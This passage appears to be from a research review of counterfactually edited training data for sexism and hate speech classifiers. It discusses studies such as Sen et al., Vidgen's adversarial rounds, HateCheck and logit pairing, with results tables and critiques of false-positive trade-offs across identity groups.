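Most recent work on counterfactual data for classifiers uses language models to write the edits, but some also includes human edits for comparison. In *SALAD*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained RoBERTa-large, a larger relative of BERT, on the sexism data that Samory's team had collected. They tested it on held-out originals, held-out edits and an outside collection of sexist statements about the workplace. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs, in percent. The third row shows simple augmentation, which replaces, inserts, deletes and swaps words without changing the label.

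| Training data | Original test | Edited test | Outside data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 92.7 | 49.2 | 81.0 |
| Originals and human edits | 91.8 | 91.8 | 83.1 |
| Originals and random word changes | 91.7 | 37.7 | 81.6 |

Performance on the edited test shows the same large recovery as in the earlier study, but the test has the same weakness, because a classifier can pass it by recognizing the editors' style. Without edits in its training data, RoBERTa-large labeled about half of the edited texts sexist.

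On the outside data, human edits improved accuracy by 2.1 points, compared with 0.6 for random word changes. Sen and colleagues also found an improvement, but theirs was much larger, at 10 points for BERT. Their figure is for macro F1 rather than accuracy and comes from a different test set. RoBERTa-large also had less room to improve, since it already labelled 81% of the outside statements correctly. If the edits were added to the original examples rather than replacing them, the larger training set could explain part of the small gain. However, extra text does not reliably help. Two other methods of rewriting text without changing its label, one of which used a language model to rephrase sentences, lowered accuracy on the outside data by about 2 points.

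### How many edits to use

Sen and colleagues also varied the share of original texts they replaced with edited ones, using only logistic regression. As the share of edits grew, in-domain scores fell steadily, while out-of-domain scores rose and then fell. The share at which out-of-domain scores peaked differed between tasks, but the researchers conclude that an equal mix of original and edited text works best.

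They suggest that classifiers trained on too many edits begin to learn cues specific to edited text. Performance should also peak near an even mix of originals and edits, because once edits outnumber originals, the words that editors leave unchanged begin to predict the label again, in the opposite direction. For sexism, replacing all the non-sexist originals with edits would make the editors' style perfectly predict the label, so edits should stop helping before that point.

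In an experiment on different types of edits, the researchers also trained BERT with smaller shares of edits, from 10% to 20% of the training data. Out-of-domain scores generally rose with the share of edits, though for hate speech they fell at 20%. This suggests that a modest number of edits can help somewhat, but it doesn't show which share is best for BERT.

The equal-size comparison also leaves out the cost of editing. Samory and colleagues paid 6 cents per label and collected five labels per tweet, so each labelled tweet cost 30 cents. Editing added 20 cents, bringing the cost of an edited tweet to 50 cents. The 912 edits in the training portion that Sen's team used therefore cost about $456, enough to label about 1,520 more tweets. A fair test for a project with a fixed budget would compare the edits with that larger number of originals. For sexism, edits might still be the better choice,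 because logistic regression trained on originals was close to chance on outside data, and more tweets collected in the same way would have the same bias.

### Automatic changes to the test posts

A classifier that has learned what makes a post sexist or hateful should give the same answer when an irrelevant detail changes. Sen and colleagues tested this with TextAttack, a program that alters texts automatically. One test replaced names of people, places and organizations with other names, and the other replaced words with synonyms. Neither change is meant to affect the label. The tests used in-domain posts, which favor classifiers trained on unedited text, so each classifier's drop from its own starting score is more informative than its final score.

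Replacing names had almost no effect. BERT trained with edits kept its macro F1 of 0.81 for sexism and 0.92 for hate speech, and BERT trained on originals lost 2 points for sexism and none for hate speech. Replacing words with synonyms did more damage:

| Task and training data for BERT | Before synonyms | After synonyms | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, originals only | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.06 |
| Sexism, with edits | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.04 |
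| Hate speech, originals only | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Hate speech, with edits | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.08 |

The researchers conclude that training with edits neither helps nor hurts on these tests. That fits the sexism results, but for hate speech BERT lost four times as much when it had trained with edits. Logistic regression lost about the same either way, 7 points with edits and 6 without. BERT may have lost more because the edits make it rely more on the few words that distinguish a hateful text from its harmless version, so a program does more harm by replacing one of those words than by replacing an unimportant one. A synonym can also be milder than the word it replaces, so the original label may no longer be quite right.

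These tests therefore provide no evidence that training on edited text makes classifiers more robust in general. Gains on outside data are also hard to predict from these tests, since the BERT sexism classifier gained the most on another source but was only slightly steadier under automatic changes.

### Edits mixed with other new data

The largest reported improvements for hate speech come from projects that mixed edited text with newly written text. Vidgen and colleagues tested the RoBERTa classifier from each round on texts from all four rounds. The table gives macro F1 in percent, averaged over five training runs. Annotators tried to fool the first four classifiers, and the last four were each trained on data from a single round.

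| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | Round 4 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 existing datasets | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| The same and round 1 | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| The same and rounds 1–2 | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| The same and rounds 1–3 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |
| Round 1 only | 92.2 | 62.9 | 47.7 | 52.4 |
| Round 2 only | 80.7 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.9 |
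| Round 3 only | 72.7 | 78.6 | 74.1 | 73.2 |
| Round 4 only | 72.3 | 76.8 | 77.2 | 69.6 |

Adding the second round raised the scores on the third and fourth tests by about 14 points. Edits first appeared in that round, so they may explain the gain. Among classifiers trained on a single round, the one trained on round 1, which has no edits, scored 47.7 on the third test. The one trained on round 2, which is slightly smaller and half edits, scored 77.4.

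But the second round differed from the first in other ways. Annotators had received the list of tactics for fooling a classifier, and the share of hateful entries had fallen from 65% to 50%. The researchers also repeated the round 2 texts a hundred times in the training mixture, because that worked best on their tuning data, so these texts dominated the mixture. Half of each test set from round 2 onwards also consists of edits. A classifier trained on edits by the same team has an advantage on these test sets, even though some of the annotators are new.

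Adding the third round changed the scores on the last three tests by only about a point in either direction. Training on round 2 alone worked about as well on these tests as training on everything up to that point. Most of the new data's effect came from the first 10,000 entries that included edits.

Vidgen and colleagues did not train a classifier on the originals alone, and they leave this experiment, with the edits as test data, to future work. Sen and colleagues made a similar comparison, with originals and edits from the same dataset. Replacing half of their originals with edits improved BERT by 3 points on outside tweets. Most of the 14-point jump in the table therefore probably comes from the other changes or from the edits in the tests.

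The Vidgen team also tested their classifiers on HateCheck, a suite of 3,728 short texts that other researchers had written to test for specific weaknesses. It has 18 categories of hateful text and 11 of harmless text that resembles hate, such as quotations of abuse by people who object to it. The classifier trained on existing datasets was 60% accurate, and the one trained on three rounds of new data was 95% accurate. Perspective's toxicity score, the best of four older systems, reached 77%. The classifier trained on round 1, which contains no edits, correctly classified 91% of the hateful texts but only 67% of the harmless ones. The classifier trained on three rounds reached 95% and 93%.

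These figures are impressive, but HateCheck resembles the training data, since it also consists partly of minimal edits. *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, a 2026 paper that uses the suite to test language models, counts 2,046 linked pairs in it, of which 600 change the label. The tactics given to annotators in round 2 also target many of the weaknesses that HateCheck tests, and the researchers found 21 texts that appear in both datasets, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. They caution that, as with contrast sets, a high score rules out only particular weaknesses.

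Kirk and colleagues began their emoji project with a classifier trained on all the data from Vidgen's team. It had an F1 score of 0.85 on the text-only test sets but only 0.49 on 593 new texts with emoji. The first week of writing and editing added about 2,000 texts, half of them edits. After retraining, the classifier scored 0.77 on the emoji texts and 0.84 on the text-only ones. Two more weeks of data brought no improvement, and the classifier scored 0.76 on the emoji texts after each.

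Here too, the edits and the new originals entered the training data together. The old training data had contained few emoji, so simply seeing hateful emoji may explain much of the gain. Results on the project's separate test suite suggest the same. The first retrained classifier's accuracy rose from 72% to 89% on the original test cases, but only from 78% to 82% on variants that turn an attack into praise, and it stayed at 92% on variants that replace the group with an unprotected target. If the edits had been the main source of the improvement, the gains on these label-changing variants would probably have been larger, although a starting accuracy of 92% left little room for improvement on the second kind.

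The retrained classifiers also did badly on sentences whose emoji had been deleted, a change that the editors had no chance to make. Deleting the disgust emoji after "My new manager is a woman" makes the sentence neutral, but the first two retrained classifiers recognized only 45% and 43% of such sentences as harmless. Every text that the editors wrote kept an emoji, so the training data contained no pair in which deleting one reversed the label.

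## Which words do the edits teach a classifier to rely on, and who bears the errors?

Most editors who rewrite a sexist post change its gender word, so a classifier trained on their edits gives gender words more weight. It then finds more sexist posts but also flags more harmless posts that mention women or men. Missed posts harm the people they attack, while wrongful flags harm people who wrote harmless posts, some of whom were describing their own lives or reporting abuse. The balance between the two errors depends on the kind of edit, the task and the test.

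### Training on one kind of edit at a time

Sen and colleagues trained separate classifiers on construct-driven edits, construct-agnostic edits and an equal mixture of both. They left out sentiment because nearly every edit to a film review changes an affect word. For the other two tasks, some kinds of edit were also scarce, so edits made up only 10% to 20% of the training data.

For sexism, BERT scored highest on outside data after training on construct-driven edits, especially when the share of edits was larger. For hate speech, it did best with a mixture of construct-driven and construct-agnostic edits. Construct-agnostic edits alone gave uneven results. Logistic regression also did best on sexism with construct-driven edits, but its hate speech results varied more.

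Part of the difference may come from the data. Only 21% of the 912 sexism edits in the training portion, about 190 texts, are construct-agnostic, so they give a classifier little variety to learn from. The hate speech dataset has thousands of edits of each kind, although the kinds are not clearly separated there.

The macro F1 score also doesn't show how a classifier improved. About half of the outside posts that contain a gender word are sexist, so a classifier can raise its score by flagging many more of them, even if a large minority of the new flags are wrong. Construct-driven edits encourage this extra flagging, so their advantage for sexism needs to be checked by counting false positives and false negatives separately.

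### What the word weights show

The weights of a logistic regression classifier show directly which words the edits taught it to rely on. In the sexism model, a positive weight pushes a post towards the sexist label and a negative weight pushes it away. The table gives some of the largest weights.

| Word | Trained on originals only | Trained with edits |
|---|---|---|
| women | 3.67 | 6.08 |
| men | 3.86 | 4.60 |
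| woman | 2.39 | 4.31 |
| man | 2.48 | 3.92 |
| girl | 2.14 | 3.92 |
| football | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| people | −1.97 | −3.37 |

Gender words are 9 of the 20 strongest signs of sexism in the model trained on the original examples and 15 of 20 in the model trained with edits. Words about sport become weaker signs of sexism, which is the method's intended effect.

In the model trained with edits, half of the 20 strongest signs that a post is harmless are general words for people, including "people", "person", "adults", "kids", "grownups" and "elders". Only "people" was in the top 20 for the model trained without edits. Editors probably used these words to replace "women" and "men". They are spurious features too, because a post can mention children and still be sexist. In "Women should stay at home with the kids", the word "kids" now lowers the sexism score.

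The two lists also differ for a reason unrelated to the edits. According to their reported settings, Sen and colleagues removed common English words before training their best sexism model with edits, but kept them for their best model without edits. That alone may explain why "in", "than" and "should" appear as signs of sexism only in the model without edits.

For hate speech, the edits removed some errors in the words the classifier relied on. In the model trained on originals, the strongest sign of hate was "love", with a weight of 11.32, and the strongest sign of harmless text was a common swear word, at −9.87. Both arose because Vidgen's annotators wrote the originals to fool a classifier, using affectionate attacks and harmless swearing. After training with edits, neither word is among the top 20 signs of hate or of harmless text.

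Slurs and the names of groups replaced them. "Immigrants" now has a weight of 2.64 towards hate and "Jewish" 2.59, while "black" moved from −2.76 to 2.29. "Women" fell from 4.82 to 2.48 but is still on the list. The strongest signs of harmless text now include "food", "cars", "cats", "dogs" and "foxes", which editors seem to have substituted for a group under attack. They also include "racists", "homophobes" and "supremacists", which should help the model recognize people who object to hate.

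### Is a gender word a core feature?

Sen and colleagues conclude that training on edited text reduces reliance on spurious features. Their main evidence is that core features make up a larger share of the highest-ranked words when the training data include edits. They decided which words are core using the same word lists that had defined construct-driven edits.

The test is partly circular because most sexism edits change a gender word, which by itself raises the weight the classifier gives such words. The measure would count that higher weight as an improvement even if the classifier had become worse at recognizing sexism.

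In the outside sexism data, 1,046 of the 1,800 harmless English posts (58%) contain a gender word. Among the hate speech tweets, 625 of the 1,260 hateful ones and 865 of the 1,740 harmless ones contain an identity term or slur. Both shares are about 50%, so in this collection the presence of such a word does not help predict whether a tweet is hateful. Sexism does require a reference to sex or gender, at least an implied one, but whether a post is sexist depends mostly on what it says about that subject.

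Sen and colleagues used a second definition of core features that does not depend on the lists. From the words that are frequent in both the training data and the outside data, they kept the 100 most informative about the outside labels. By this measure, the advantage of training with edits was much smaller for sentiment and sexism. For hate speech, the model trained on originals had the larger share of these words beyond a certain rank. This list is also imperfect, since it includes accidental words such as "purple" for sexism and "elvis" for sentiment.

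A similar analysis of BERT found a much smaller difference between the two kinds of training for sexism and sentiment. The researchers advise against drawing firm conclusions because methods for ranking the words that matter to BERT are unreliable. They also warn that training a classifier to rely more on identity terms can lead it to flag people who disclose or report abuse.

### HateCheck and the harmless sentences it contains

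Testing that warning requires harmless texts that contain the same words as hateful ones, and *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) provides a suite of them. Vidgen also led the work on the hate speech dataset that supplies the edits, which matters for one of the results below.

The team reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organizations that deal with online hate. Several complained that moderation systems flag people who quote an abuser in order to criticize them. From 59 candidate abilities for a classifier, the team kept 29 that it could test with short English texts and clear labels. It left out humour, for instance, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful.

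Each ability has its own set of test cases, and most cases come from templates. The template "I hate [group]" produces one sentence for each of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. The researchers wrote every harmless case by making a minimal change to a hateful one. For example, they changed "I hate immigrants" to "I love immigrants". Other harmless cases negate an attack, quote it to criticize it or aim it at an object.

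Five annotators labelled each of 3,901 cases and agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.93. The researchers dropped 22 cases that fewer than four annotators had given the intended label. They also dropped the other cases from the same templates, so that every group had the same number of tests. This left 2,563 hateful and 1,165 harmless cases.

Röttger and colleagues first used the suite on two BERT classifiers, each trained on a widely used collection of tweets, and on two commercial tools. Sentences that negate an attack, such as "No Muslim deserves to die", were the hardest to classify. The BERT classifiers labelled 12% to 13% of them correctly, and Perspective, the best tool overall, labelled 4% correctly. One BERT classifier labelled only 21% of neutral sentences such as "I live with two immigrants" as harmless, and the other labelled 59% as harmless.

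Errors also fell unevenly across groups. On sentences that differ only in the group they name, one of the two BERT classifiers was right 35% of the time for women and 69% to 74% for the other six groups. The other was right 37% of the time for disabled people and 52% for women, while Perspective stayed close to 80% for every group. Most of these sentences are hateful, so a low score mainly means that the classifier misses attacks on that group. None of these systems was trained on edited text, so the edits did not cause their bias against mentions of groups.

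### Errors on real posts that name a group

*Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up study, measured the two errors separately. It used the same training data and classifiers as in 2021 and tested the classifiers on HateCheck and on a subset of the outside posts. For sexism, the subset contains only posts with a gender word; for hate speech, only tweets with an identity term or slur. A classifier that relies on these words alone cannot do well on the subset, because every text in it contains one.

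The table gives the results on the outside posts.

| Task and classifier | False positive rate, originals only | False positive rate, with edits | False negative rate, originals only | False negative rate, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, BERT | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Sexism, logistic regression | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Hate speech, BERT | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Hate speech, logistic regression | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.53 |

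Training with edits raised the false positive rate and lowered the false negative rate in all four cases. On a test set of 1,178 sexist posts and 1,046 harmless ones, the BERT sexism classifier trained without edits wrongly flagged about 167 harmless posts and missed about 754 sexist ones. When trained with edits, it wrongly flagged about 387 and missed about 389.

Whether that is a good exchange depends partly on whether BERT got better at telling sexist posts from harmless ones or just flagged more of everything. Subtracting both error rates from 1 helps distinguish the two, because it gives the share of sexist posts flagged minus the share of harmless posts flagged. A rule that flags every post, or flags posts at random, scores 0. BERT scored 0.30 with edits and 0.20 without them, so it did get somewhat better at telling the posts apart. The hate speech classifier improved by a similar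 amount, from 0.20 to 0.33.

Each score, however, describes a classifier at one confidence threshold. Lowering the threshold for the classifier trained on the original data would also reduce its misses and increase its wrongful flags. Sen and colleagues give no results for other thresholds, so part of the improvement may have been possible without the edits.

The trade-off looks much worse where sexism is rare. In the test, 53% of the posts are sexist. Suppose instead that only 500 out of 10,000 posts with a gender word are sexist, and that the error rates stay the same. The classifier trained with edits would then catch 155 more sexist posts than the one trained without them, but it would also wrongly flag 1,995 more harmless posts, or about 13 for each additional catch. A platform that removes flagged posts automatically could hardly accept this, but one that only sends them to human moderators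 might.

The harm from these flags also falls unevenly. Every harmless post in the test mentions a gender or a group, and the people most likely to write such posts include members of the groups that the classifier is supposed to protect. The researchers cite reports that commercial systems have flagged and deleted posts by activists. Their test doesn't distinguish activists' posts from ordinary conversation, so it cannot show how many of the 220 extra flags were on posts reporting sexism.

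### The same classifiers on HateCheck

Sen and colleagues used all of HateCheck for the hate speech classifiers and its cases about women, 373 hateful and 136 harmless, for the sexism classifiers.

| Task and classifier | False positive rate, originals only | False positive rate, with edits | False negative rate, originals only | False negative rate, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, BERT | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
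| Sexism, logistic regression | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Hate speech, BERT | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Hate speech, logistic regression | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

After training on edits, the BERT sexism classifier mainly flagged more cases on this test, catching about 60 more hateful ones and wrongly flagging about 23 more harmless ones. It still told the two apart poorly, and no better than without edits. Subtracting both error rates from 1 gives 0.10 with edits and 0.11 without. Macro F1 still rose from 0.49 to 0.53 because almost three quarters of the cases are hateful, so flagging more makes the classifier right more often.

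HateCheck is an awkward test for a sexism classifier, though. Its hateful sentences about women use the same templates as those about Muslims or immigrants. They express hatred or threats, while the sexism data are mostly opinions about how women are or should behave. Röttger and colleagues suggest adding misogynistic tropes to future versions. HateCheck's harmless sentences are a fairer test, and the classifier trained with edits flagged half of them.

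The BERT hate speech classifier is the exception to the pattern. Adding edits to the training data cut its false positive rate from 0.24 to 0.08 and its false negative rate from 0.35 to 0.13, which means about 186 fewer wrongful flags and 564 fewer misses. The researchers found that the cases only the classifier trained with edits got right included kind statements about minorities, such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". They note that 55% of the hate speech edits change an affect word, so the training data contain many pairs in which the group stays the same but the sentiment towards it changes.

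That explanation is plausible, and it fits the weights, since a model that takes "love" as a sign of hate will fail on such sentences. But HateCheck closely resembles the edited training data, and the two projects share a leading researcher. On real tweets that mention a group, the same classifier missed fewer attacks, but its false positive rate rose from 0.36 to 0.43. The edits therefore helped it with simple sentences of the kind annotators write, but people who post real tweets about a group are wrongly flagged more often.

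### Wrongful flags by type of edit, and the case for mixing

BERT had its highest false positive rate on HateCheck after training on construct-driven edits, for both hate speech and sexism. The same was true on the outside posts for hate speech, but the order was unclear for sexism. For sexism on HateCheck, the extra false positives came with a higher macro F1. For hate speech they did not, and mixing the two kinds of edit reduced false positives without lowering macro F1.

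The researchers present most of these results as charts, but they give exact figures for text from the same source as the training data, again limited to texts that name a gender or group. The table compares false positive rates after training with 20% edits and with no edits.

| Task and classifier | Originals only | Construct-driven edits | Construct-agnostic edits | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
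| Sexism, BERT | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Sexism, logistic regression | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Hate speech, BERT | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Hate speech, logistic regression | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

Construct-driven edits have the highest rate in every row, but the differences for BERT are small in absolute terms. The sexism test has 385 harmless texts, so the increase from 0.25 to 0.29 is about 15 texts. The hate speech test has 40, so the increase from 0.02 to 0.08 is two or three texts.

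The amount of edited text may matter as much as the kind. With the standard sexism mixture, in which randomly chosen edits make up a quarter of the training data, BERT's false positive rate on these texts was 0.41, well above the rate for any of the three kinds of edit at 20%. The standard mixture also replaces half of the non-sexist originals, which provide a classifier's examples of ordinary, harmless mentions of women, with edits.

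Sen and colleagues recommend a diverse set of edits and advise caution with construct-driven ones, which they note are often easier to write. Mixing edit types makes sense because edits that keep "women" and change the claim put the word under both labels. The sexism data could also include edits in the other direction, which would turn harmless posts about women into sexist ones while keeping the word "women". The word would then be a weaker sign of sexism. Nobody has made such edits for this dataset, so whether they would reduce wrongful flags is untested.

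### Swapping group names without changing the label

Another remedy uses edits that don't change the label. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) begin with a classifier of toxic comments that gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. They replace the group name and require the classifier to give both sentences the same score. They call the new sentence a counterfactual, but its purpose is the opposite of an edited example's in CAD, because it teaches the classifier which words should make no difference.

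They compared three ways of using the swaps, with a neural network trained on 160,000 Wikipedia comments and a list of 50 identity terms, 35 of which they used in training:

- Blindness replaces every identity term with one placeholder, so the classifier knows that a group is present but not which one.
- Augmentation adds the swapped comments to the training data under the original label.
- Logit pairing adds a penalty during training. The classifier minimizes its usual error plus λ × |g(x) − g(x′)|, where g is its score before conversion to a probability, x is a comment, x′ is the comment with another group name, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

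The main measure is the average difference between the predicted probabilities for a comment and its swapped versions. On harmless comments it was 0.140 without any remedy. Blindness reduces it to zero by design, and logit pairing, which penalizes the difference, reduced it to 0.002 at the strongest setting. Augmentation, the remedy closest to CAD, adds examples instead and reduced it only to 0.127.

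Logit pairing lowered the toxicity score of "Some people are gay" from 0.98 to 0.14. Blindness lowered it only to 0.61 and raised the score of "Some people are straight" from 0.02 to 0.61. However, most of the benefit of logit pairing was limited to the identity terms used in training. For terms left out of training, the strongest pairing reduced the difference in scores only from 0.091 to 0.076.

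The classifiers ranked comments about as well overall, but their errors shifted in the opposite direction from those after the sexism edits. Classifiers with a smaller difference between groups flagged fewer harmless comments and missed more toxic ones. Garg and colleagues examined 83 toxic comments that only the original classifier caught, and found 20 that only the paired one caught. The average difference between groups in the share of toxic comments detected also rose from 0.082 to 0.112, although the difference in the share of harmless comments correctly passed shrank.

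For hate speech, label-changing edits reduce misses and label-preserving swaps reduce wrongful flags, so it makes sense to combine them, but none of these experiments did. The combination suits sexism less well because swapping the group can change the label. Replacing "women" with "immigrants" in a sexist sentence may leave it hateful, but it is no longer sexist.

### Stereotypes that fit only one group

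The same difficulty arises within hate speech. Some attacks depend on the group they name, and Garg and colleagues call the pairs made by swapping that group asymmetric. "That's so gay" is an insult in many forums and "That's so straight" is not, so a classifier that must score them equally will either miss the insult or flag a harmless remark. One of the researchers judged the pair asymmetric for 27 of the 83 newly missed comments. This supports the objection, but asymmetry doesn't explain the other 56 misses, so pairing also weakened detection where swapping the group should not have changed the label.

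The team tried to avoid asymmetric pairs by applying the penalty only to harmless comments, reasoning that stereotypes mostly occur in toxic ones. But the penalty still affected toxic comments, where the average difference between groups fell from 0.241 to 0.029, because the network had learned nearly the same internal representation for all the group names and used it in both kinds of comment.

Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, choose the swaps individually. In a sentence that tells Mexicans to go back to their own countries, replacing "Mexicans" with "Hispanics" preserves the meaning, but replacing it with "women" does not. They used GPT-2, an early language model trained on web text, to calculate how probable each version of a sentence is, and kept a swap only if the new sentence was at least as probable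 as the original. The method therefore relies on GPT-2's stereotypes. For example, a sentence that links Muslims with terrorism becomes less probable with most other groups, so those swaps are dropped and the classifier is not trained to score them the same as the original.

An earlier version of the work, *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues, 2020), measured how often this matters in about two million posts that each mention one group. The posts came from Gab, a social network with many extremist users. The group mentioned was the most probable of all the options in 2.9% of posts and ranked in the top tenth in 13.9%. Strongly specific posts are a small minority on this measure, although the sample covers all mentions of a group, not just hateful ones.

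In the 2021 study, three annotators read posts in which the original group was the most probable one, with the group's name removed. They chose the right group from four options 74.9% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When they had to choose the better of two swaps, they agreed with the language model 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The annotators were members of the research team, so neither figure is independent.

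The researchers then trained BERT on posts from Gab and from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The table gives the F1 for the hateful class, in percent, and how much the false positive rate varies across group names on harmless *New York Times* sentences. Lower variation is fairer.

| Training method | F1, Gab | F1, Stormfront | Spread, Gab | Spread, Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 73.3 | 78.5 | 6.6 | 11.5 |
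| Group names hidden | 71.2 | 70.9 | 2.5 | 8.3 |
| Pairing with all swaps, harmless posts only | 70.0 | 77.6 | 7.7 | 5.0 |
| Pairing with groups of the same category | 62.1 | 80.3 | 0.2 | 9.8 |
| Pairing with probable swaps only | 73.3 | 82.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

Choosing swaps by probability gave the best or tied-best F1 on both datasets and made wrongful flags much more even across groups. It is the only method in the table that improved fairness on both datasets without lowering F1 on either. The evidence for the reasoning behind it is weaker. If the classifier had learned to take account of stereotypes about particular groups, its scores should still differ when someone changes the group in a stereotyped sentence. They differed much less, by 0.75 on average for the Gab model compared with 2.22 without a remedy. The 2020 paper predicted large differences on such sentences and suggested that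 many stereotypes are not hateful, but the 2021 paper treats small differences as the better result.

Later work has found more limits to what can be swapped. One sentence can indicate a person's identity through several words, such as *Christian*, *church* and *she*, so *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) changes them together. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which extends the suite to ten languages, drops the tests for reclaimed slurs and for harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalent. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) uses a hand-made list of Dutch group names and treats some groups on existing lists, such as Sikhs, as irrelevant to hate speech in the Netherlands. A list of swaps therefore has to be remade for each country and language.

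*Same Sentence, Different Construct* counts how many templates in the original HateCheck allow one group's name to be swapped for another's. Of the 553 templates that name a group, 421 appear in identical form with the same label for all seven groups. The other 132 are specific to particular groups, and 81 of those concern reclaimed slurs. Tests built from the 421 shared templates can reveal that a classifier treats groups unequally, but they contain no attack that works against only one group.

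Newer systems still show this bias. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, reports that they both wrongly flag and miss posts about groups, and the 2026 study of HateCheck finds that current language models judge hate differently depending on the group. Neither study tests training on human edits. The 2022 experiments are still the most direct evidence on that question, but they cover only two small classifiers and one set of real posts for each task.

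## Can language models write the edits for harmful-language data as well as people do?

In published comparisons using models from 2024 or earlier, people wrote better edits for hate speech than language models did. For sexism the gap was smaller, and the best classifier was trained on a mixture of human and automatic edits. Automatic editing is cheap, and nobody has to write abuse. In *Rise and Pitfalls of Synthetic Data for Abusive Language Detection*, Casula (2024) lists harm to annotators, privacy and outdated datasets among the problems that researchers hope to reduce with machine-written data.

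### Three automatic editors and their instructions

In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) gave three language models the task that human editors had already done for the sexism and hate speech datasets. Polyjuice is a version of GPT-2 that other researchers had trained to vary a sentence according to a code, such as one for negation, without aiming for a particular label. The other two, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) and Flan-T5 large (an open model with 0.8 billion parameters), follow written instructions.

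The model's instructions were similar to those the crowdworkers received. It had to remove as much hate speech as possible, change as little as possible and produce a sentence that someone might really say. The prompt also included a good and a bad edit of a tweet that called it weird for girls to have ugly handwriting. The bad edit replaced "girls" and "boys" with "people". The good edit kept both words and changed the judgement, saying that beautiful handwriting was nice in either. The researchers used the same wording for sexist texts, so the prompt didn't mention sexism. For hate speech, they also needed edits that turned harmless texts into hateful ones.

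ChatGPT and Flan-T5 each wrote three versions of about 13,500 texts, and the researchers picked one version of each text at random. Using ChatGPT cost $162.22, including labelling every test text. The sexism crowdworkers earned 20 cents per edit, and at that rate the same 40,600 edits would have cost about $8,100.

### How much the programs changed, and whether the label changed

The table gives the average number of tokens (roughly, words) that each editor changed and how similar in meaning the edited text was to the original. A separate language model scored the similarity, with 1 meaning the same.

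| Editor | Words changed, sexism | Words changed, hate speech | Similarity, sexism | Similarity, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.4 | 6.7 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Polyjuice | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Flan-T5 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| ChatGPT | 11.6 | 14.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

ChatGPT changed far more of the text than people did. For example, it turned "I do not like female engineering teachers" into "I do not have a preference for female or male engineering teachers." Polyjuice changed the same sentence to "I do not like female managers teachers", which is ungrammatical and still sexist.

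Two of the researchers read 100 edits by each program for each task, without seeing the originals, to check how often the label had changed. Their independent labels agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.67 for sexism and 0.76 for hate speech), and they settled disagreements by discussion. Overall, 57% of the automatic sexism edits and 70% of the automatic hate speech edits kept the original label. For ChatGPT alone, the figures were 14% and 42%, which implies about 79% and 84% for the other two programs combined. By comparison, labellers found that only 2.3% of the human sexism edits were still sexist.

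### What classifiers learned from each kind of edit

The team trained RoBERTa, Flan-T5 and a support vector machine on each kind of edit, keeping the training size equal and using the same proportions of edits as in the 2021 experiment. They also trained each classifier on a random mixture of human and automatic edits. Each RoBERTa result is an average over five runs.

They also tested on more outside data than in 2021. For sexism they used three collections with about 30,000 posts in total, and for hate speech they used four with about 66,000, from sources including Reddit and Gab. They added HateCheck to both. No test set contained any of the edits.

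The researchers present the macro F1 scores as charts. RoBERTa scored highest overall, and the order of the training sets was as follows:

- For hate speech, human edits gave the best average on outside data, ahead of ChatGPT's edits.
- For sexism, the mixture gave the best average, and human edits and ChatGPT's edits also beat training on originals alone.
- Edits by Polyjuice and Flan-T5 gave poor results on outside data for both tasks.
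- On text from the original source, classifiers trained on human edits did worse than those trained on originals alone, as in the earlier experiments.

Human edits did better than ChatGPT's on hate speech, and the difference was statistically significant in all five runs. The mixture did better than ChatGPT's edits on sexism, and that difference was significant in four of the five runs. With test sets this large, a difference of about one point can be significant, so these tests show that the order is reliable but not that the gaps are large.

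The human edits also had an advantage because people had checked them and thrown out the failures. The researchers deliberately left the automatic edits unchecked, since the reason for automating is to avoid manual work. ChatGPT's sexism edits might have matched the human ones if someone had removed the 14% that failed, but the study did not test this.

The mixture's success on sexism is surprising because, by the failure rates above, more than 40% of its edits were probably still sexist but labelled harmless. It contained edits from each source in proportion to the number available, and about half came from Polyjuice and Flan-T5. The failed edits may have kept the word "women" under the harmless label, which would weaken the link between gender words and sexism that human edits strengthen. That would help on the two largest outside collections, in which only 11% and 24% of the posts are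 sexist. Nobody has tested this explanation.

### Why the automatic edits fell short

The study directly measured two faults, edits that leave the label unchanged and edits that change too much. To examine individual edits, Sen and colleagues also scored how much each text helps a classifier predict its assigned label. The score, called pointwise V-information, is

log₂ (probability of the label given the text ÷ probability of the label without any text).

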